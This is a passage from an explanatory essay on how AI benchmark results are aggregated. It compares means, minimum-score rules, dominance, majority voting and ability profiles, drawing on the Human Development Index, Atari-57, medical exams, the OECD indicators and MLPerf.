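Fourati also compares GPT-4's combined score of 7 with a score of about 6 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The 6 belongs to GPT-4o, a later model, and is itself a harmonic mean, calculated after adding 1 to every score. GPT-4o's plain average on the same tasks is 22.8, close to GPT-4's plain average of 27 on the ten abilities. Scores on the two tests are similar whether both use a strict mean or both use the plain average, so this comparison can't show which mean is better.

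### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced a similar choice with the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. For twenty years the index was an arithmetic mean, and critics complained that a gain in one component could fully offset a loss in another. In 2010 the programme switched to a geometric mean.

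Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, agreed with the complaint but objected to the remedy. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), he calculated how much extra income would raise a country's score by as much as one extra year of life expectancy. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. These values were lower than under the old index, especially in poor countries.

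Part of the gap arises because the index gives each additional dollar less weight as income rises, but Ravallion showed that the weight on longevity had also fallen. In a geometric mean *G* of *m* components, a small gain in a component *x* raises the mean by *G*/(*mx*) per point. Suppose a country scores 50 for longevity, 50 for schooling and 5 for income. Its geometric mean is 23.2. Because the income score is so low, a point of longevity adds only 0.15 to the mean, less than half the 0.33 it would add under the arithmetic mean. A point of income adds 1.55.

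GPT-5's scores are an extreme case of this. With Fourati's floor, doubling its speed score from 30 to 60 would raise its geometric mean by 7 percent, and so would doubling its memory score from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Ravallion's later article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), added that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He also found that, with the data held fixed, the new formula substantially lowered the scores of countries with low development, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

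Francisco Rodriguez, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new index. By Ravallion's account, Rodriguez thought it was incorrect to calculate money values for longevity from the HDI, and considered limited substitution between the components an improvement. Ravallion replied that the degree of substitution is a matter of trade-offs, so Rodriguez could not care about substitution while dismissing trade-offs. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* also defended the index, disputing the charge that it was biased against African countries.

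Ravallion has the stronger argument. A designer can reasonably refuse to treat an index as setting a monetary value on human life, but the formula still determines which improvements move a country up. On an AI leaderboard, developers can choose what to work on according to how much each improvement raises the average. Under a geometric mean, raising one near-zero score by a point could help a developer more than large improvements elsewhere.

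His preferred alternative was an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which averages the components after raising each to a power *r* between 0 and 1. It ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with *p* = *r*, so it limits substitution without letting one zero reduce the total to zero. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5's power mean is 50.1 with the published floor and 51.5 with a floor of one point, so the value invented to replace zero barely affects the result. The designer still has to choose the exponent.

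That choice also has drawbacks. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. It traces each fault to a particular assumption and shows how to build an index without either fault. A designer who changes the mean therefore needs to check how much of one component offsets a loss in another, as well as the resulting rankings. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) makes that check possible for a recent index of countries' productive capacity by publishing a formula for the trade-off and reporting the components beside the total.

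## What do minimum scores show, and what do they cost?

Geometric and harmonic means make a low score more expensive to offset, but they still allow it. A leaderboard that wants to forbid offsetting can use minimum scores in three ways:

- Rank models by their lowest score and ignore everything else.
- Require a set score on every benchmark and report only which models pass, as the driving test does.
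- Exclude every model that misses a minimum on any benchmark, then rank the rest by their mean. This is a *two-stage rule*.

Ranking the three-model table by lowest score gives B 41, C 30 and A 20. Under the other two rules, the result depends on where the designer sets the bar:

| Minimum on every benchmark | Models that pass | Order by mean among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
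| 21 to 30 | B, C | B, C |
| 31 to 41 | B | B |
| 42 or more | none | – |

Model A ranks second if the minimum score is 20% and is excluded if it is 21%, a difference of five questions on a 500-question test.

Each model's result under these rules depends only on its own scores, so adding near-copies of B can't change the order of A and B, as it can under win rates. Saturated benchmarks usually have no effect either. All three models meet any minimum up to 94 on S1, S2 and S3, and none has its lowest score on any of them. Saturated benchmarks do have an effect when the minimum falls within the narrow gap between the models' scores. A minimum of 95.5 on S2 would exclude C, which scored 95, for falling three questions short out of 500.

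Education and professional licensing already use two-stage rules. According to Yocarini's *Testing in Higher Education* (2019), first-year psychology students at Erasmus University Rotterdam needed an average grade of 6 out of 10 and at least a 4 in every course. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* (2017) describes licensing exams that add a few must-pass items to an ordinary total score.

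### The hardest benchmark sets the lowest score

Under a lowest-score ranking, A could score 100 on every benchmark except U2 and still come last. The ranking therefore depends mostly on whichever benchmark is hardest. A and B both have their lowest scores on U2, and C has its lowest on U1.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. Models score between 4.6 and 27.5 percent on counting, even as their overall accuracy rises, so no model's lowest score can exceed 27.5 percent, however well it does on the other 20 abilities. Qwen-3.8-Max scores lower on counting than Seed-Evolving, a weaker model overall. Users who need objects counted should know about this weakness, but all the models share it, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them for other tasks.

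Ranking models by their lowest score also requires comparable scales, because it uses the smallest number regardless of what that number measures. On the HELM Long Context leaderboard, the best summarization score is 0.176 and the best MRCR score is 0.256, while the worst score on any other task is 0.35, so every model's lowest score is on one of those two tasks. Summarization hardly affects the mean on that leaderboard, but it would help decide the ranking by lowest score, simply because its metric, ROUGE-L, produces small numbers.

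Rescaling can also change the order. Suppose U1 is a multiple-choice test with four options per question and the other benchmarks are open-ended. If the designer rescales U1 so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, C's 30 becomes 6.7, and C falls behind A, whose lowest score is still 20.

### Atari-57 and the games that agents failed

Research on video games offers a well-documented case of averages that hid complete failures. Atari-57 is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers use to test agents that learn by trial and error. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to *human-normalized scores*:

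score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 100. Scores are not capped at 100, and agents can go far above it in some games.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first agent of this kind to beat the human reference on all 57 games. They compared it with several earlier agents from DeepMind, including MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, and NGU ("Never Give Up"), which gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

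| | MuZero | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662 | 3,422 | 4,766 |
| Median | 2,382 | 1,360 | 1,933 |
| Games above human level | 51 | 51 | 57 |
| Capped mean | 89.9 | 95.1 | 100 |
| 10th percentile | 75.7 | 107.8 | 184.4 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03 | 64.1 | 116.7 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but did no better than random play on some games, such as *Venture*. Its score of 27,469 on *Beam Rider* adds 482 points to its mean, while raising its score on a failed game from random play to human level would add less than 2. The median can also hide failures because it is the 29th of the 57 scores in order, so an agent could score zero on the 28 games below it without changing it.

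The *capped mean* counts any score above 100 as 100 and any score below 0 as 0 before averaging. An agent can then reach 100 only by matching or beating the human reference on every game. Below that, high scores still offset low ones, but points above 100 no longer count. The capped mean also reflects how far an agent falls short, which the count of games does not. MuZero and NGU both fell short on six games, but their capped means imply that NGU averaged about 53 on the games where it fell short and MuZero about 4.

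Attention to the worst games also shaped Agent57's design. Some games that earlier agents had failed, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, require hundreds of actions before the first reward. In *Skiing*, the player receives the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. R2D2, an earlier agent, could beat the human score on *Skiing* when set to weigh distant rewards heavily, but that setting made it unstable on other games. Agent57 instead learns 32 policies, ranging from highly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and a controller chooses among them for each game as training proceeds.

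Meeting the minimum on every game took much more training than meeting it on most. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion to pass it on *Skiing*.

A bar set at human performance can also be much harder to clear in one game than in another. The human reference for *Skiing* is –4,336.9 and the best possible score is –3,272, so even perfect play gets a normalized score of only 108. On *Beam Rider*, the same nominal bar was less than 1 percent of what MuZero achieved. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the reference scores may understate what people can do. For each game, they also report the highest average an agent reached at any point in training, which makes the bar easier to clear than a single final test would.

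Later work still aimed to beat the human reference on every game, but with less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME that did this with about a 200th of the experience Agent57 needed. After 200 million frames, MEME scored higher on *Asteroids* than Agent57 did after 90 billion.

### Humanity's First Exam

A minimum can apply to individual answers as well as to whole benchmarks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

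The Google researchers gave the exam to 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly. A stricter scoring method counted a family only if a model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and variants. Under that method, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

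Within a family, this is a conjunctive rule, because three correct variants can't make up for a wrong fourth. Across families, the score is still an average, so a model that always fails at counting but succeeds at everything else can get the same total as one whose failures are scattered.

The stricter score is useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every answer. But it isn't on the same scale as the single-try score, because it falls as more answers have to be right, even if the model is equally good. If a model gets each answer right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89 percent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 percent of the time.

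The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong in four tries, and they favored questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection suits a test of weaknesses, but it raises the failure rate. The failures are also concentrated in one area, with 73 percent of the wrong answers involving visual perception.

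### The chance of failing a good model

Benchmark scores are noisy, so each added minimum gives a good model another opportunity to fail by chance. Suppose a leaderboard requires 90 percent on each of five 200-question tests, and a model's true success rate is 92 percent on all of them, so it should pass. Under the binomial distribution, the model has an 87.8 percent chance of getting at least 180 questions right and passing any one test. Its chance of passing all five is 0.878⁵, or about 52 percent.

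The table compares this rule with one that requires 90 percent on the 1,000 questions combined:

| True success rate | Passes one test | Passes all five tests | Passes on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on every test | 99% | 95% | over 99% |
| 92% on every test | 88% | 52% | 99% |
| 88% on every test | 23% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 92% on four tests, 85% on the fifth | – | under 2% | 76% |

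The combined score is much fairer to the model with 92 percent on every test, but it also passes the uneven model in the last row three times out of four. A minimum on every test is meant to catch such models. The separate minimums almost always reject the uneven model, but they also reject nearly half of the attempts by a model that meets the standard.

Adding questions makes a good model less likely to fail by chance. With 1,000 questions per test instead of 200, the model with 92 percent everywhere would pass all five about 95 percent of the time. Raising the minimum score instead would let fewer weak models pass but fail more good ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Lonkar proposes accepting a system for reading financial documents only if a one-sided confidence bound on its critical errors is within the limit. At 95 percent confidence, that rule would require at least 188 correct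 answers out of 200 here. A model with a true rate of 92 percent would pass one such test 18 percent of the time and all five about once in 5,000 attempts.

That may be the right choice where an undetected failure would have very serious consequences. Lonkar also points out that even a perfect result leaves some doubt. After *n* correct answers and no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 1.5 percent for 200 questions. A 200-question test therefore cannot show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes fewer than one error in a hundred.

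### What exam researchers found

Onishi (2018) studied the same choice using results from 251 doctors who took Japan's certification exam in family medicine between 2015 and 2017. The exam has four parts: simulated consultations scored by physicians, communication scored by the actors playing patients, a multiple-choice test and a portfolio of cases. At most 8 percent of candidates failed any single part. But 47 candidates (18.7 percent) failed if they had to pass all four parts, compared with 12 (4.8 percent) if the result depended on a weighted total.

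Onishi also reports a reliability of 0.33 for the conjunctive rule and 0.86 for the total, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The first is a *kappa*, which measures how consistent pass–fail decisions would be beyond what chance would produce. The second measures the consistency of the scores themselves, and even very consistent scores can give inconsistent decisions about candidates near the bar. Still, the binomial example would lead one to expect lower reliability for the conjunctive rule. Combining the two parts based on simulated consultations, so that candidates had to pass three parts instead of four, raised the kappa to 0.50.

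Separate minimums can protect patients from a doctor who is dangerously weak in one area, which a good total score can't do. Onishi doesn't conclude that exams should abandon them, but recommends weighing that protection against the loss of reliability.

At Heidelberg University's medical school, students had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, fitted a statistical model to the results of 147 students to estimate how many truly fell short. Per 1,000 students, their estimates come to:

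| | Truly below the standard | Truly meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 23 | 977 |
| Fail on the first attempt | 19 | 34 |
| Still fail after two retakes | 11 | 2 |

Most of the unqualified students fail on the first attempt, but almost two thirds of the students who fail are qualified. So few students are truly below the standard that even a small error rate among the 977 qualified students produces more wrong failures than there are unqualified students. The same problem would arise on an AI leaderboard if nearly all the models on it met its minimums.

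With retakes, nearly every qualified student passes, but so do more than half of the unqualified ones, who need to be lucky only once on each exam. Möltner and colleagues assume that students learn nothing between attempts, which makes retakes look worse than they would be for students who study.

AI developers can repeat tests much more easily than students can. In the binomial example, a model with a true rate of 85 percent on one test passes that test about once in 40 attempts. If its developer could run each test ten times with fresh questions and report the best result, the model would pass all five tests about 23 percent of the time without improving. A leaderboard with minimum scores therefore has to limit attempts or count all of them.

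When students must pass every exam, the combined decision can be slightly more consistent than the decisions on the separate exams. Möltner and colleagues found kappas for consistency of 0.33 to 0.41 for three separate exams and 0.47 for the combined decision. This result qualifies a statement they quote from Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, that under conjunctive rules "the least reliable score controls whether a student will pass." All of these kappas are still low, and slightly more than half of the students who failed would have passed an equivalent set of exams.

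Yocarini simulated the middle ground between an average and a full set of minimums, using data from the Rotterdam psychology program. These are the error rates for a required average of 6, averaged over many combinations of test quality, number of tests and number of retakes:

| Minimum grade in each course | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3% | 55% |
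| 3 | 6% | 48% |
| 4 | 12% | 41% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% |
| 6 | 37% | 14% |

As the minimum rises, more qualified students fail and fewer unqualified students pass. But each row defines "qualified" differently, because Yocarini decides who ought to pass by applying that row's rule to students' true ability. A student who is excellent in seven courses and poor in the eighth may be qualified in the first row and unqualified in the last. The table shows how consistently each rule achieves its own aim, but not which aim is right.

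Which kind of rule was more accurate depended on the requirement. With a required average of 5.5, the purely compensatory rule made the wrong decision for 6 percent of students, while a rule requiring 5.5 in every course did so for 24 percent. With the requirement at 6.5, close to the students' average ability, the compensatory rule was wrong for 23 percent and the per-course rule for 10 percent.

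Yocarini also cites a result that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1962. Even if the aim is to pass only candidates whose true ability meets the minimum on every test, the best rule for noisy scores allows some compensation. One reason is that test scores are usually correlated. Suppose two models each score 89.5 on a test with a minimum of 90, and one scores 97 on four related tests while the other scores 90. The first is more likely to have a true rate above 90 on the test it narrowly failed, because its other high scores are evidence of the ability that test measures. Using them as evidence is different from letting them offset a real weakness. High scores on unrelated benchmarks would provide no such evidence.

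### Who sets the bar?

Zieky and Perie recommend a long procedure for setting an exam's minimum score. Policymakers first state what decision the score is for and what benefits they expect from it. Educators then describe what a person at the required level can do. A panel, ideally of 10 to 15 trained judges, turns that description into a provisional minimum score. Policymakers may adjust it, for example because they would rather pass someone who deserves to fail than fail someone who deserves to pass. The organizers document every step and later check whether the minimum score is having the intended effects.

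Zieky and Perie say that there is no purely objective method for setting cut scores and no "true" values for them. Early researchers often assumed otherwise, according to *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text from the National Council on Measurement in Education. In the late 1970s, the critic Gene Glass replied that attempts to set standards were "either blatantly arbitrary" or rested on arbitrary premises.

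Glass's objection is strongest for candidates near the bar, since those just above it are practically indistinguishable from those just below. It is much weaker for candidates far from the bar, because people who disagree about whether a driver should need 43 or 44 correct answers out of 50 can still agree that 15 is too few. Documenting the procedure can't remove the arbitrary element, but it lets others see and challenge the judgments behind the minimum score. NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes professional standards under which test organizers should describe how they chose the judges and obtained the judges' ratings.

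Some clinical exams in medicine require students to pass a minimum number of stations, each testing a different skill, as well as reach an overall score. *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* reports that examiners typically set this number in advance with little justification and don't adjust it for the stations' difficulty. The paper tests ways to set the number afterward, based on how candidates at the required level performed.

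Lonkar gives the opposite advice for AI systems: fix every limit before anyone looks at the results. This is sensible because a designer who had seen the scores in the three-model table could choose which models pass. A bar of 20 would keep A, a bar of 25 would remove it, and a bar of 40 would leave only B. The two recommendations are compatible if the designer fixes the standard and the method in advance, then uses the method to adjust the minimum score for the difficulty of the questions.

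AI researchers have often used human performance as a shortcut for setting the minimum score. That makes the minimum easy to explain, but the human reference scores for *Skiing* and *Beam Rider* show how much its difficulty can vary, and underpaid annotators set part of the human baseline on SuperGLUE. A human average also isn't necessarily what a user needs. A law firm that will accept defects in 3 percent of its memos has a reason for that limit that doesn't depend on anyone's benchmark score.

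### What a pass leaves out

A pass–fail result discards the differences among the models that pass. Agent57 and MEME both beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games, so they tie on the number of games passed. But on *Alien*, Agent57 scored about 253,000 after 90 billion frames and MEME about 84,000 after 1 billion. Badia and colleagues still saw room for improvement after their agent beat the human reference on every game. They noted that MuZero's results showed how much higher the average could go, and that all agents were still far from optimal play in some games.

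A two-stage rule keeps some of this information by using the mean to rank the models that pass, but this brings back the mean's trade-offs. With a minimum of 60, a model that scores 76 on four benchmarks and 60 on a critical fifth averages 72.8 and beats a model that scores 70 on all five. The minimum limits how weak the winner can be on the critical benchmark, but above that limit, the other scores can still outweigh the weakness.

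Reynolds argues that a report has to preserve whatever detail later claims will need, because a summary can make importantly different results look the same. Suppose one legal research tool produces 1 defective memo in 200 and another produces 5 in 200. Both meet a firm's limit of 3 percent. If the firm later takes on work with a limit of 1 percent, it won't be able to tell from a list of tools that passed that the second one no longer qualifies.

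## Can a profile replace the single number?

Evaluators can also publish a *profile*, which lists a model's results by benchmark or ability without combining them into a total. Each row of the three-model table is a profile.

Burnell and colleagues made an early case for finer reporting in *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (2023). They asked researchers to break results down by features of the task and to release the result for each test item so that others could run their own analyses. The drawback of a profile is that it doesn't produce an overall winner, though some comparisons can be made without a formula for combining scores.

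### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. In the three-model table, B dominates C, so ranking B above C requires no trade-off between benchmarks. A scores highest on four benchmarks but lowest on U2, so it is *incomparable* with both B and C, meaning that it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them.

Some claims of progress hold even if strengths can't offset weaknesses. In the AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven abilities and tied on three, so it dominates GPT-4, and the weights affect only the size of the gain. On SuperGLUE, neither Vega v2 nor the human baseline dominates the other, because people scored higher on three of the eight tasks. The claim that the system had overtaken people therefore depended on the average.

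Dominance can easily disappear when scores are noisy. B leads C by only one point on S2, or five questions out of 500. If the scores in the table are the true success rates, C will beat B on at least one benchmark in about 30 percent of retests of both models on 500 new questions per benchmark.

Dominance also becomes rarer as a profile gets longer. If each benchmark is an independent coin toss between two models, the chance that one of them wins on all *m* benchmarks is 2^(1−*m*), which is 6 percent for five benchmarks and 0.2 percent for ten. A much stronger model that wins each comparison 90 percent of the time, independently, would win on all five benchmarks 59 percent of the time, but on all 57 MMLU subjects only about 0.25 percent of the time. A model that wins on one real benchmark tends to win on others too, so dominance is more common than it would be if wins were independent.

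One remedy is to count a gap as a tie when it is within the margin of error. With 500 questions per benchmark, all four of A's leads over B are that small, including the four points on U1. Only B's lead on U2 is clear, so B would dominate A. Such a tie doesn't prove the models are equal. With ten times as many questions, A's lead on U1 would also be clear, and the two models would be incomparable again.

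### Partial rankings

A *partial ranking* leaves some pairs incomparable. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses such rankings to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Its main example covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and two refinements of it, Adam and momentum.

The comparison covers eight test problems and two criteria: the lowest error an optimizer reaches in a fixed time and the time it takes to reach a set error. On each problem, one optimizer ranks above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the other. If one is faster and the other more accurate, they are incomparable. One of the eight rankings orders SGD and momentum but leaves Adam incomparable with both.

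Rodemann and Blocher measure how typical each of the eight rankings is instead of merging them. They count a ranking as lying within a group of rankings if it includes every comparison the group's members all share, and if each of its own comparisons appears in at least one member. A ranking's *depth* is roughly the share of informative groups that it lies within.

The most typical ranking had a depth of 0.65 and put all three optimizers in order. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where plain SGD beat both of its refinements. Rodemann and Blocher suspect that this ranking was unusual because the other seven problems use more modern networks. A benchmark designer who cares only about modern networks could drop the problem, but someone who still trains the older kind would want to see its result separately.

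### Majority voting

A buyer who needs a full ranking can order the models by pairwise majority. Model A beats both B and C by four benchmarks to one, and B beats C by five to none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

Munda and Nardo call this kind of rule noncompensatory because the size of a win doesn't count. B's 21-point lead on U2 can't make up for its four small deficits. But A's four small leads still make up for its one large deficit, and would do so even if A scored zero on U2. Majority voting is therefore a poor safeguard for someone who worries about serious weaknesses.

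In a weighted majority vote, a benchmark's weight is the number of votes it gets, which is closer to what most designers mean by importance. In an average, the weight sets an exchange rate between scores. If the other four benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, B beats A on a weighted average once U2 has about 7 percent of the weight, but U2 would need more than half for B to win a majority vote.

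Saturated benchmarks also count as much as any others. Three of A's four wins over B come from the saturated benchmarks S1, S2 and S3, and without them the two models would tie at one win each.

Majority votes can also contradict one another. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on MMLU's formal logic questions. The voters here are three measures of performance on one test instead of different benchmarks:

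| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and outputs count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and output length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so none can rank first. The researchers searched sets of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

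### When majority voting gives a consistent order

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Real measures don't produce every combination, and *Beyond Arrow* describes three patterns under which majority voting always gives a consistent order:

- **Single-peaked:** It is possible to line up the models so that each measure has one favorite place on the line and ranks models lower as they get farther from it on either side. On a line from small to large models, for example, speed might favor the small end and accuracy a point farther along.
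- **Group-separable:** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each measure ranks one group entirely above the other.
- **Distance-restricted:** No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

There must be at least three measures, and for single-peaked and group-separable rankings the number must be odd.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once. On MMLU's questions about human aging, three models each came first on a different measure, but one version of GPT-4 never came last. It beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

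The three-model table is single-peaked too, because B never comes last. Since the number of benchmarks is odd, majority voting gives a consistent order, with A first despite its score of 20 on U2. A consistent order can still depend on a trade-off that a buyer would reject.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often the patterns occur in HELM's MMLU results. They used 83 sets of models and 42 combinations of three to six measures, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 46.5 percent of the settings, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects. Majority voting can also give a consistent order when none of the patterns holds. Overall, it gave a consistent order in 93.7 percent of the combinations of setting and subject, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings.

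The results depended heavily on which measures voted:

| Measures | Single-peaked | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy measures | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy measure and two efficiency measures | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are weak evidence for majority voting. HELM's four accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the answer key, so they rank models almost identically. Two of them can outvote a measure of speed nearly every time, so the result is consistent because it is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. In the last row, where the measures conflict more, almost one case in five had no consistent order. The 60 randomly chosen sets also contained only three to five models each, and all three patterns became less common as sets grew.

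If majority voting gives no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning data and results. Majority voting gave a consistent order on 40 datasets and a single model that beat all others on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was shorter than the full list of models.

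### The OECD's nine scales

Some organizations publish profiles and leave out the total. In June 2025, the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that domain. These were the ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Level | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
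| 2 | social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

The ratings are too old to describe current systems. They leave out even the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The OECD expects AI to advance at different rates in different domains, and wants policymakers to be able to track its strengths and weaknesses separately. It suggests that reaching level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Under this conjunctive rule, strength on one scale could not offset weakness on another.

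Another reason a total would be hard to interpret is that each rating describes the best system of any kind, so different systems set different ratings. *From PISA to AI*, a post by the OECD team, explains that the top system for creativity was AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program. Older symbolic systems reached level 2 on problem solving, while language models reached only level 1. The nine ratings average 2.4, but no single system had all nine abilities at those levels. The average would also treat every step between levels as equal, although the OECD defines the levels by differences in kind.

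The OECD did later build a composite from the same profile. Its AI exposure measure compares the nine ratings with the abilities that occupations require and produces an AI Capability Gap index. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs have the lowest total gap. A total makes occupations easy to rank, but it lets a close match in language offset a wide gap in manual skill. The OECD also notes that some occupations are more exposed to language systems and others to robots, a difference visible only in the separate gaps.

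### MLPerf's missing summary score

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks for the computer systems that train and run AI models. Early plans included a summary score, which MLPerf (2018) described in slides from June as a concise indicator of general performance that would encourage the field to move in a common direction.

The organizers then decided against a summary for the training benchmarks because it would require weights, and no single set suits all of MLPerf's users, who work on everything from translation to product recommendations. Another reason was that many companies submit results for only some of the benchmarks, because their hardware targets particular uses or can't run every test. At the Hot Chips conference in 2019, MLPerf said it didn't summarize results but recommended a weighted geometric mean, presumably for people who wanted to calculate their own summary.

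Each MLPerf training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. One in the first version required 74.9 percent accuracy on a well-known set of images. Speed therefore can't make up for poor accuracy. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists the times in a table that users can filter by test.

A profile is also easier to update than a total. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that MLPerf replaced two outdated tests in November 2025, one for language models and one for image generation. Replacing a test changes one column of a profile, whereas each new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed every model's total.

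### Matching abilities to tasks

A profile of abilities can also help predict which tasks a model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, assembled 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks into a collection called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, using written rubrics that people can also apply. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. A puzzle about someone's false belief, for example, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

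The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. Unlike win rates and z-scores, these estimates don't depend on which other models took the test.

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't help. Comparing the averages would suggest success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

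They argue that an aggregate score depends on the test as well as the model, and gives little idea of what the model can do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, but a user can't tell from this whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy. The profiles also revealed patterns that a total would hide. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, mathematics and understanding people.

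For the most accurate predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on the demand ratings. It outperformed methods that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. Such a predictor may let one ability partly compensate for another, but only if it learns to do so from actual successes and failures. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of failure before an AI model answers.

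Evaluators can also publish a profile alongside a ranking. The ImpactBench website shows both, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compare its summary of each model to a nutrition label. Across the ten models, conversations passed 80.6 percent of the checks for beneficial behavior on privacy and security, but only 45.9 percent of those on learning and skill development. A parent choosing a homework helper would need a model's learning score more than its overall rank.

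### Haberman's test

A longer profile isn't always more informative. A score on one part of a test may be so noisy, or so similar to the total, that the total is a better guide to the ability that part is meant to measure. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to check whether this is the case.

Let *τ* be a model's true score on one benchmark, meaning the score it would average over endless sets of similar questions. An evaluator could estimate *τ* from the observed score *x* on that benchmark or from the observed total *M*. Haberman compares how much of the variance in true scores each one explains:

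from the benchmark's own score: Var(*τ*) / Var(*x*)

from the total: Cov(*τ*, *M*)² / (Var(*τ*) Var(*M*))

A separate score for one skill is worth reporting if it predicts a model's true score on that skill, meaning the score without measurement error, more accurately than the total does. It can fail this test because it is unreliable or because it is too closely related to the total.

Here are the results for the three-model table, with 500 questions per benchmark and mean accuracy as the total:

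| Share of true variance explained by | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the benchmark's own score | 0.65 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| mean accuracy | 0.83 | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

U1 and U2 pass, while all three saturated benchmarks fail. On S2, the scores differ by less than random error alone would typically produce, so they are no evidence of a real difference between the models. Three models are far too few for a serious estimate, but the same problem arises whenever models score nearly the same, because noise then makes up much of the difference between them.

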